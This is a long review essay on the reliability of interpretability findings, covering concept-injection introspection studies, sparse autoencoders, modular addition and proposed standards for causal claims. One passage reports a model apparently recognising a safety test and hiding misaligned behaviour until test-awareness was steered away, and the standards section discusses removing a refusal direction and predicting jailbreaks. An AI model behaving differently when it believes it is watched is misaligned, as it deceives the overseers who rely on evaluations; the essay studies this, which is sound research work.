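In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that some Claude models can detect when a researcher adds a concept to their activations, and can sometimes name it. If models can report accurately on their own internal states, researchers could understand and monitor them more easily. Within a year, other teams had repeated the experiment in open models. The finding that models can detect an injection held up better than the finding that they can identify the concept.

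### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used steering to test whether a model can report a change to its own activations. For the concept "bread", the procedure is:

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records its activations just before it answers. Subtracting the average activations for many other words leaves a vector for bread.
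2. In a new conversation, the researcher explains that they can inject "thoughts" into the model and will do so on some trials.
3. They ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
4. From just before the question until the end of the answer, they add the bread vector to the activations in one layer.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, reported a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's production models produced no false positives in 100 trials without an injection, which puts the false-positive rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

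Lindsey concluded that current models have "some functional introspective awareness", but that it is highly unreliable and depends on context. Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend causally on the state it describes, and not to come from reading the model's own earlier output. The report must also draw on an internal representation of that state, rather than simply turn the state into words. Lindsey did not directly show that the models meet this last requirement, and acknowledged that the mechanism might be shallow and narrow.

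According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Lindsey found it more interesting that the model noticed an injection than that it named the concept. A model steered towards bread tends to talk about bread anyway, so naming it may require no self-knowledge. There is no such obvious link between a bread vector and the answer "yes, I detect an injected thought". But the success rate counts only trials with both, and each has less interesting explanations:

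- Injection could make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.
- It could do so only for questions worded like this one.
- The model could register that something is unusual without distinguishing a change to its activations from other oddities.
- It could name the concept only because the vector steers it to talk about that concept.

### Testing for a general push towards "yes"

Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no rise in "yes" answers. In small models, however, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that a general shift towards "yes" fully explained the models' apparent detections. The same shift occurred when the models were asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

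Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, used a stricter design. They injected a vector for one of nine concepts while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, processed the first part of a fixed conversation, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. Any effect on the answer had to come from information the model had stored while processing the earlier text. With a plain prompt, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt explained how a transformer could access its earlier states, injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

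Questions with obvious answers moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but such questions can hide a large push. The rise from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 80. If a control question started at 0.001% (an illustrative value), the same push would take it only to

0.001% × 80 ≈ 0.08%.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, largely answered this objection for two larger models by measuring the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". On control questions, injection usually left this ratio unchanged or lowered it.

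Questions a model is unsure about are a more sensitive test. Pearson-Vogel's team included four based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection raised the probability of "yes" on these by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts this probability changed more than it did for the question about injection. With the explanatory text, the probability for the question about injection changed by 39.1 points, more than for the misconception questions. Under some prompts, part of the apparent detection may therefore only reflect how injection affects uncertain answers.

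Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. These raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts, so a disturbance of that size is not enough by itself to produce the larger increase. But Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that disturbances of the same size can do different amounts of damage.

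### Asking about another model

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Detection, averaged over injection strengths, peaked at 53.9% of coherent answers in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such trials, so its true false-positive rate could be nearly 10%.

To test for a bias tied to the wording, they showed the model a transcript of the experiment and asked whether *another* model had received an injection. The transcript gave no evidence about whether it had, and they still injected the vector into the model that was answering. At many layers, the model answered "yes" about as often as in the original test, so a "yes" at those layers is poor evidence of self-knowledge. At some early layers, it answered "yes" much less often about the other model than about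 itself.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own states. They later lost confidence in that interpretation because the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they asked about the model itself in a similarly long prompt, detection at the early layers fell to a similar level. A short prompt about another model got far more "yes" answers than the long one, though often still fewer than the original question. Length therefore explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it.

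Qwen also made false claims when asked other questions in the same format. With an injection at layer 30, it claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of trials. In 16.3% of coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection rates for real injections were about 30% to 60% at comparable settings. The wording can therefore account for a substantial share of the detections, but these controls do not reproduce the whole effect.

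### Why the models guessed "apple"

Both models named the right concept much less often than they detected an injection. Correct identification peaked at 13.9% in Qwen and 12.9% in Llama. The most common wrong guess in both models was "apple", which made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guesses the concept.

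They also argued that if the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses would resemble that concept. This argument is weaker than the low identification rates, because they told the AI grader to count any related concept as correct, so only unrelated guesses could be marked wrong. But lenient grading cannot explain why so many guesses fell on one word, and it makes the low rate of correct answers stronger evidence.

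Three further experiments separated detection from identification:

- The researchers made the concept word the model's previous reply. At every layer, this improved identification more than detection, with largest gains in Qwen of 17.7 and 11.4 points. Without an injection, the word alone never led to a claimed detection.
- They stopped the injection before the answer began. Qwen detected it nearly as often, but mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in a middle or late layer.
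- They measured when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

One would expect this if the vector gradually steers the answer towards the right word after the model has claimed a detection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that some information about the concept remains after steering stops. They removed the vector, listed the nine concepts in random order and asked the model to answer with a number, so a tendency to write words related to the concept could not produce the right answer. They read the model's preferences from a late layer and recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept they had injected, slightly more than the information gained by narrowing nine equally likely concepts to three.

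The information was very uneven across concepts. With the explanatory text, the model chose "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, but it also chose it 43.0% of the time on average across all nine concepts. The 1.66 bits came from the best of 24 prompts, and under that prompt the yes-or-no detection was no better than chance. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace of the concept can persist without the model recognising that it was injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

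### Detecting something unusual

In Lindsey's experiment, the statements "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separated the two by adding trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials.

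That alone isn't surprising, because the only other option was that nothing had happened. The more informative test added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama then performed near chance, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention" for both kinds of manipulation. Gemma-3-27B, which had largely reproduced Lindsey's result in the simpler test, also failed to distinguish the two kinds.

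Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that manipulating the text also changes the activations, so a model might have access to its state but be confused about what caused it. This is a fair defence of internal access in general, but it does not support the narrower claim that the model recognises an intervention on its activations. In their experiment, the model did about as well when the prompt wrongly said that they had retrained its weights.

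Asking a model where an injection occurred avoids the problem that the injection can bias it towards answering "yes". In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made a strong injection at the first layer and 37.7% of the time when they made it six layers later, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

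In the first-layer setting, a simple probe on the activations identified the right sentence 99.1% of the time. On the same network before training, its accuracy was 37.2%, compared with 11.3% after the researchers shuffled the labels. The untrained network, which researchers also used as a null model for sparse autoencoders, shows that the architecture alone can carry a detectable trace of a disturbance to later text. A model that answers correctly may only be using this trace, which would not require any broader access to its own computation.

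### A circuit that turns off the default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the components behind detection in Gemma-3-27B. Lindsey was one of the authors. They analysed the model's MLPs with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate what a layer does instead of rebuilding its activations. They propose that detection works as follows:

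1. Many features in the layers just after the injection respond to the disturbance. Different concepts activate different combinations of these "evidence carriers".
2. The evidence carriers suppress a group of later "gate" features, which normally favour the answer "no".
3. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "yes".

Interventions support the central role of the gates. When the team returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into a normal one produced detection claims in up to 25.1% of trials. The gates mattered less for naming the concept. When the team supplied the beginning of a "yes" answer and let the model complete it, returning the gates to normal reduced correct identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This is a different kind of evidence for Lederman and Mahowald's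 separation of detecting a concept from naming it.

The study also provides evidence against the explanation that a single direction pushes the model towards "yes". If one direction were responsible, a vector and its opposite should not both trigger detection. For pairs of easily detected concepts, the team injected the difference between the two vectors and, separately, the opposite of that difference. In 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered detection.

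Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model reported an injected concept in 42.3% of trials without an injection, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training, false positives fell to almost zero only after preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart therefore seems to come from later training. It may also be stronger than the model's normal answers suggest, since removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%.

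A circuit like this is more than a simple bias, but it could be part of a general detector of unusual states, so it does not answer Singh and colleagues' objection. Transcoders also only approximate the original layers, as Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*.

Zou and colleagues studied attention heads in three smaller models. They injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked the model to pick the position or answer "none". One group of heads affected whether the model reported any position, and one or two later heads helped select which one. When they redirected the later heads' attention to another position, the models most often reported that position instead. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was below chance.

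Macar and colleagues had found no attention head that mattered much by itself. The tasks may explain the difference. In Macar and colleagues' task, the injection was still present where the model began its answer, so attention did not have to carry information there, whereas Zou and colleagues changed only a single earlier position.

### Later tests of naming

In November 2026, a stricter control for steering gave the best evidence so far that a model can have some access to injected content. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that process both images and text. Each model was shown a blank grey image, had a concept injected during its answer and was asked about an injected thought. Gemma-3-27B detected the injection and gave the exact word in 31.3% of trials. The control kept the injection but asked only for the first word that came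 to mind, and the model gave the right word in 3.3% of trials.

Steering therefore does not fully explain why Gemma named the concept, unless the answer to the comparison question was unusually hard to steer. It may have been, because the strength of a model's default answer depends heavily on the wording. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests without injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, but 2.4% when asked to pick a random one. Using more than one comparison question would make the result more convincing.

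None of the other five models showed an advantage over steering, although one of them did not follow the comparison prompt. Gemma's own ability dropped sharply when the image contained an unrelated object. Detection fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and detection with correct naming, scored with a slightly looser standard for matching words, fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Strong injections often led Gemma to report the concept as something it could see.

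As of late 2026, there is good evidence that some models can detect an unusual change in their activations, and that a general bias towards answering "yes" does not fully explain their reports. The evidence that they can identify what changed is weaker and differs between models. The claim that models can report injected concepts has partly returned in a narrower form, like the claim about coherence in photosynthesis. All of the follow-up experiments used open models, and researchers outside Anthropic cannot inject vectors into Claude, so it is unclear how far the corrections apply to the models behind the original result.

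## What the cases share and where they differ

Each of the eight disputes began with a striking signal and a cause that seemed to explain it. Research on magnetic sensing has produced several such claims, and the table lists only the one about pigeons' beaks.

| Case | Signal | First cause named | Rival cause | Deciding test | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis | Long-lived beats in laser signals | Superposition of excitons | Molecular vibrations | Mutants with altered exciton energies | Long beats mainly vibrational; benefit to the bacterium not shown |
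| Anaesthesia | Potency follows solubility in oil | Drugs dissolving in membranes | Drugs binding to proteins | Same correlation in a lipid-free enzyme; mutant mice | Protein target established for some injected drugs; inhaled drugs unresolved |
| Ultrasound | Brain activity and movement | Neurons firing at the focus | Hearing the pulses | Deafened animals; sound alone | Many early responses auditory; smaller effects without hearing well supported |
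| Magnetic sensing | Iron-rich cells in the beak | Magnetic nerve endings | Immune cells storing iron | Antibodies that identify cell types | Cells mostly macrophages; sensor unknown |
| Induction heads | In-context learning appears when the heads form | Induction heads | Function vector (FV) heads | Removing one kind and sparing the other | FV heads matter more for few-shot accuracy in larger models |
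| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | High reconstruction and interpretability scores | Features the model learned | Structure in the text; flexible fitting | Random networks; partly frozen SAEs | Average scores are weak evidence; some stricter tests detect learning |
| Stored facts | Restoring one activation recovers a fact | Storage in middle-layer MLPs | Several layers contribute; edits open new pathways | Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact | Tracing is a poor guide to where edits work; storage site unresolved |
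| Injected concepts | Models report and name a concept | Awareness of internal states | Bias towards "yes"; steering; noticing anything unusual | Control questions; scoring detection and naming separately | Detection well supported in some models; naming weaker |

### Five kinds of error

The original signal was usually real. Other groups reproduced the beats in photosynthetic proteins and the responses to ultrasound, and they found that open language models also report injected concepts. Some claims about magnetism did fail at this first step, including the preferences of fruit flies in a maze. In most cases, though, repeating the original experiment would have seemed to confirm a mistaken explanation. The errors arose in the interpretation, in five ways:

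- **The signal had a second source.** Vibrations and pairs of excitons both produce beats, and heads that score high for induction also tend to score high for function vectors.
- **The signal appeared without the cause.** Solubility in oil predicted how strongly anaesthetics inhibit an enzyme that contains no lipid, and SAEs scored well on networks that had learned nothing.
- **The intervention had a side route.** Ultrasound reached the brain through the ear, and a patch can reach the output through a pathway that the model normally leaves unused.
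- **The label was wrong.** The beak cells did contain iron, but they were not nerve endings. "Recognises an injected thought" may likewise be the wrong name for an ability to notice that something is unusual.
- **The effect was real, but nobody had shown its function.** Coherence could last for a picosecond without helping the bacterium, and an edit can change a fact in a layer that never stored it.

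A single claim can involve several of these errors. The 2007 account of photosynthesis was wrong about the source of the beats and also included the assumption that they were useful, so finding the right source did not settle whether they had a function.

### Corrections with assumptions of their own

Many of the corrections also relied on debatable assumptions. Inferring a short coherence lifetime from the width of a spectral peak requires a theory of how the protein moves. The critics who found contamination on magnetic trout cells may have introduced it with their own reagents. FV heads had an advantage over induction heads because researchers select them by their effect on few-shot answers. The luciferase experiment has held up better than most, probably because its main conclusion assumes little more than that the enzyme contains no lipid.

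A narrower version of the original claim often returned. The narrower claim is well supported for ultrasound, for the role of induction heads in predicting repetitive text, and for the detection of injected concepts. Long-lived coherence sustained by vibrations and a lipid mechanism for inhaled anaesthetics are so far only possibilities.

### Two claims that held

For comparison with the eight disputes, here is one claim from each field that survived its main tests.

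ATP powers much of the chemistry in animal cells, and the enzyme ATP synthase makes most of it. By the mid-1990s, biochemical experiments and a crystal structure suggested that a central shaft turns inside a ring of six protein units. When detached, the enzyme's head runs in reverse and splits ATP, which should also turn the shaft. In 1997 Hiroyuki Noji and co-workers fixed single heads to glass, attached a glowing protein filament to each shaft and filmed the filaments under a microscope. With ATP present, some filaments made more than a hundred turns, always in the direction predicted from the structure. Random motion could make a filament wobble, but it could not make one turn that many times in the same direction.

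The energy adds up as well. The motor's torque is about 40 piconewton-nanometres (pN·nm), and it uses one ATP for each third of a turn. Each ATP therefore supplies

40 × 2π/3 ≈ 84 pN·nm

of work, which is about as much energy as splitting one ATP releases in a cell. In 2004 Hiroyasu Itoh and co-workers tested the function directly. They attached a magnetic bead to the shaft and used magnets to force it round the other way, and the enzyme made ATP. They detected the ATP with luciferase, the same firefly enzyme that had undermined the lipid theory of anaesthesia.

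The best-known example in interpretability is modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They proposed that it works as follows:

1. It represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
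2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using standard trigonometric identities.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

With only one value of k, the best wrong answer would score cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998, barely less than the correct answer's 1. The network instead adds the scores for five values of k, which reach their maximum together only at the correct answer.

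A formula can fit a network's output without describing how the network produces it, so the interventions matter most. The five values of k correspond to ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each. When the team kept only those directions, the loss halved, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. When the team removed those directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. The results were broadly consistent across other moduli and networks with different numbers of layers. The small set of inputs also helped because the team could test every possible sum, whereas there is always more text on which a language model might behave differently.

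These networks first memorise their training examples and much later, quite suddenly, start to solve new sums. By tracking the five frequencies identified in the explanation, Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had formed gradually before that improvement, which could not be seen from accuracy alone.

However, a similar network may not use the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared standard attention with a version that gives every position equal weight. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock, and found that the equal-weight network used a different one, the Pizza. Instead of adding two angles, the Pizza averages two points on a circle, and its scores are

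|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the network less confident when the two points lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre and hardly indicates a direction. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in the equal-weight network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

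The difference between the Clock and the Pizza is now disputed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the networks Zhong's team had published. They grouped neurons by frequency and found that both networks add the two points as the Pizza does. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both networks as carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm.

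The networks still differ. The correct answer's score depends less on a − b in the standard network than in the equal-weight one (0.85 versus 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less dependence). Whether the networks use two algorithms or two versions of one depends partly on the level of description. The periodic representation has held up, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image-generating model too. Nanda and colleagues' claim to have "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm now looks too strong, because researchers still disagree about how the network combines the two inputs.

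### Two audits of interpretability papers

Two audits from 2026 examined how often interpretability papers claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues chose 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 to cover the main methods. They rated each of the 186 claims twice on Pearl's causal scale, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording asserts. A linear probe, for example, counts as association, but "encodes" counts as a counterfactual claim, which is two steps higher. Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had wording that ranked above the method (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The gap was two steps in 12.4% of claims.

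The result depends on how one reads common phrases. Twelve of the 99 gaps rested only on a conventional verb or the word "the", as in "the circuit". Without them, the rate falls to 47.0%. The paper's coding rules also place "encodes", an important verb, on the highest step, but its checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main ratings under human oversight. The team checked 43 claims against the original papers and found that 84% of the claims needed no correction. Seven models then rated all the claims again from a fixed prompt. Their gap rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and Opus 4.5 gave 41.9%. Agreement about the wording of claims was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance for substantial agreement. Even close agreement would not show that the ratings were right, because the models learned from much of the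 same literature. The headline rate is therefore much less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

Even a well-replicated finding can count as overstated. One of the audit's unnamed examples does so because it calls an algorithm fully reverse-engineered.

Lin and Liu looked instead for the assumptions that would let an experiment single out one cause. None of the ten papers in their first sample had a section stating them. In a second sample of 30, two human coders judged that 19 to 26 papers offered a performance measure, such as the size of a patching effect, in place of those assumptions. The range reflects two ways of settling the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu also report that none of these 30 papers had such a section, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they could not have found one. The first sample is better evidence of whether papers include these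 sections, although only one person coded it.

Neither audit examined biophysics papers, so they do not show whether interpretability researchers overclaim more than biophysicists do.

### Where the analogy is weak

Interpretability researchers have large advantages over biophysicists. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that they can observe a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and intervene at any point with any precision. In biophysics, a mutation that shifts the energy of one exciton may also change other things in the protein. Null models are also much quicker to produce in interpretability, because randomising a network's weights takes only moments.

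These advantages do not prevent the errors described above. A patch can be numerically exact and still activate a pathway the network does not normally use. Perfect repeatability can also mislead, because rerunning a test on the same network returns the same numbers and gives no information about other prompts or training runs.

Biophysicists have established theory that limits what is possible. Meister showed by calculation alone that the forces proposed for magnetic control of cells were billions of times too weak, and the rotation of ATP synthase could not use more energy than ATP supplies. Interpretability has a few such limits. For example, a one-layer transformer cannot chain two attention heads to form an ordinary induction head. But there is no general theory of how large a patching effect could be or how many features a model can hold, so an implausible claim is harder to dismiss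 without an experiment.

Interpretability researchers also have more freedom than biophysicists to choose their units of analysis. Biophysicists can isolate a protein or a pigment, though they still have to choose, for example, whether to describe coherence between pigments or between excitons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and lie along directions. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

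Modular multiplication shows how much the choice of waves can matter. Researchers had looked for the waves that explain addition and found nearly all frequencies, which suggested a much messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to that choice. Modulo a prime number, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In the paper's analysis of the network by exponent, only a few frequencies remained and the algorithm became readable.

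Developers also replace language models quickly. Biophysicists can still test the protein from the 2007 experiment, and any correction applies to the same molecule in living bacteria. Much of the evidence about language models comes from GPT-2 and other small or outdated systems, and these findings have limited practical use unless they carry over to newer models.

### Whether the true mechanism matters

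Williams and colleagues argue that complex systems rarely have one correct division into parts. A biologist may study an organ, a cell or an ion channel, and each can belong to a genuine mechanism. They think interpretability researchers should judge a description of a network by how well it helps people understand causes, make predictions and intervene, instead of looking for a single true mechanism.

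Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the company's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by how well they reconstructed activations. The team now considers this a mistake. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. They mostly did not, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. It now recommends measuring progress on concrete tasks and trying the simplest methods first.

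The team's main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it recognised the test. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little about the rest of the model.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further and recommends assuming that the mechanistic approach will fail. It argues that people cannot compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to grasp without losing the rare cases in which safety failures often occur. It also says that none of the field's findings have held up over time. The work on modular addition is an exception, but it concerns a tiny network, so it does little to answer the argument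 about size.

The main reply to the pragmatists is that success on one task may not last. Joshi and colleagues argue that such success supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the same task and fail elsewhere. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* adds that people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, especially as models change. One critic commented on the post that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, so full understanding is probably out of reach. The DeepMind team accepts the narrower worry about its own tasks, noting that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only models that openly state a plan to lie.

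The history of anaesthesia partly supports both sides. Solubility in oil predicted the potency of most anaesthetics very well, whatever their site of action, and that was useful in itself. But the rule failed for long alcohols and some halogenated compounds, and no one could have predicted these exceptions from the rule alone.

The Sonnet 4.5 result also shows that a practical use can depend on a claim about mechanism. The 8% is a good estimate of hidden misbehaviour only if the vector removed the model's awareness of being tested and did little else. If it disrupted the model in other ways, the intervention may have caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind team itself calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

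## Standards for controls, causal tests and replication

Neither biophysics nor interpretability has an agreed procedure for deciding how strongly to word a mechanism claim. The disputes above suggest one. For example, suppose researchers compare a chatbot's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. They find a direction that separates the two and say that it carries refusal.

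### Seven checks and the wording each supports

1. **Name the rival causes first.** The papers that started the excitement over photosynthesis did not consider vibrations. Refused requests also differ from answered ones in topic and vocabulary, and the direction could track either. Until researchers have tested such rivals, they can say "this direction is a candidate for refusal".
2. **Run the method on a null model.** An enzyme without lipid reproduced the correlation behind the lipid theory of anaesthesia, and SAEs scored well on random networks. The researchers could fit a refusal direction in a copy of the chatbot with random weights. If the trained chatbot separates the requests clearly better, they can say "training gave the model information that distinguishes these requests".
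3. **Match the controls to the intervention.** Flipping the ultrasound source over removed the sound along with the beam. When researchers remove the refusal direction, they should compare it with directions from the same fitting procedure whose removal changes the activations by a similar amount. A larger effect supports "removing this direction reduces refusals more than comparable edits do".
4. **Remove the claimed part and spare its correlates.** Removing induction heads did little special harm in larger models once researchers spared the function vector heads. If r is the refusal direction and u is a direction for harmful content, both of length one, researchers can remove only r − (r·u)u, rescaled to length one. If refusals still fall, they can say "refusals depend on more than the information about harm in this direction".
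5. **Test normal operation.** A patch in GPT-2 small changed the answer through a pathway that the model normally left unused. Researchers should therefore check whether refusals of ordinary requests rise and fall with natural activity along the direction, and whether holding that activity at its average changes which requests the model refuses. This supports "the model uses this direction when it refuses requests of this kind".
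6. **Predict a new result.** Some attention heads passed three standard tests and then failed when a researcher moved their activations into another prompt. The refusal researchers could predict which jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, will work, based on how far each one lowers activity along the direction. If they are right, they can say "the explanation also holds for these jailbreaks".
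7. **Have another team repeat it.** Fruit flies' preference for a magnetic arm of a maze did not reappear in a much larger experiment. Success by a second team supports "this model has a refusal direction", without the qualification "in our experiments". Saying the same of other models requires testing them.

The order matters because a later check, such as replication, can't make up for a missing earlier one.

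A claim about "requests of this kind" also needs to specify which inputs it covers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an SAE "refusal" feature that researchers had identified in chat-formatted text and that failed to generalise to web text. The paper also describes a hypothetical translation model in whose training text every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes this model choose a masculine word could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and only sentences that mention one without the other can show which.

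Barez and colleagues propose a simple measure of whether an intervention is specific to one behaviour:

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / sum of |effects| on all tested behaviours, including the target.

If removing the direction changes refusals by 0.40, politeness by 0.15 and translation by 0.05, the specificity is 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67. But if the researchers leave out politeness, it rises to 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89. The score therefore means little unless they choose the other behaviours before seeing the results.

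### When a random direction is too easy to beat

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, showed how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of control. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In Llama-3.2-3B, this cue raised the share of answers with that option by 63.8 percentage points, but fewer than 1% of the model's explanations mentioned the expert. The study tested whether the explanations nevertheless depended on the cue internally.

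The test had three steps:

1. Eftekharizadeh recorded how the activations changed when the cue named a different wrong option, and fitted directions for these changes. On new questions, the directions accounted for about 95% of the variation.
2. The model then explained a fixed answer while Eftekharizadeh removed the matching direction from the activations at the point where the model gives its answer.
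3. Eftekharizadeh measured how far this shifted the probabilities for the first token of the explanation. On the scale used, 1 is the shift from actually changing the cue.

Removing the cue direction produced a shift of 0.0028 (95% interval 0.0022 to 0.0035). This was reliably larger than the shift from removing random directions drawn from the same overall distribution as the activations, even though removing those changed the activations nearly twice as much. Many researchers would have stopped there and concluded that the explanation uses the cue.

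Eftekharizadeh also shuffled the labels recording which options the cues had named and fitted new directions by the same procedure. These directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, and removing them changed the activations by about as much as removing the cue direction did. The claim failed because a rule fixed before the final analysis required the upper end of the 95% interval for this share to be below 50%.

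A random direction is easy to outperform because most directions have little to do with how these prompts differ. The shuffled-label directions come from the same differences between prompts as the real one, so they better test whether the correct labels matter.

Shuffled-label directions may be too strict a control. Each one is a mixture of the recorded changes, and the cued option accounts for most of the variation in those changes. A shuffled-label direction therefore probably still contains information about cues, though not about the right pair of options. The result may mean only that the effect is not specific to one pair of options, which is a weaker conclusion than that it is unrelated to the cue. The effect was also only 0.28% of the shift from changing the cue, so the study does not show how often this control would overturn a large effect.

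Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment did not establish that the explanation depends on the cue. The model might still use the cue through a pathway the experiment did not test.

The study also patched activations from the answering stage into the explanation. The output shifted by 0.194 when the activations came from a prompt with the same cue and by 0.189 when the cue was different. Apparently, almost any activation from that stage would have had about the same effect.

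An edit can also appear to succeed only because it is large. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the 50% rule when Eftekharizadeh replaced the activity along the cue direction instead of removing it. But the cue edits were about three times as large as the shuffled-label edits and twelve times as large as the random ones. Giving every direction a length of one does not make the edits equal in size, because activations extend further along some directions than others.

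### Why a small p-value is not enough

The same problem can arise in the refusal example. Suppose the chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests normally and 50% after researchers remove the direction. The effect is 0.40. They then fit 1,000 directions to shuffled labels, and 30 of these reduce refusals by at least as much. The p-value is

p = (1 + 30) / (1,000 + 1) = 31/1001 ≈ 0.03,

which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But if the shuffled-label directions reduce refusals by 0.28 on average, they reproduce

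0.28 / 0.40 = 70%

of the effect.

The p-value is misleading by itself because it depends on how many shuffled-label directions reach 0.40, not on how close the others come. If their effects are normally distributed with a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.064, about 3% will reach 0.40. But a typical one cuts refusals from 90% to 62%, which is about 70% of the 0.40 effect. Only the remaining 12 percentage points depend on having the right labels. Testing a million shuffled-label directions would make the p-value more precise, but a typical one would still produce about 70% of the effect.

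The researchers could fairly write that removing the direction lowers refusals by 40 points, 12 more than removing an average shuffled-label direction, but not that the direction accounts for those 40 points.

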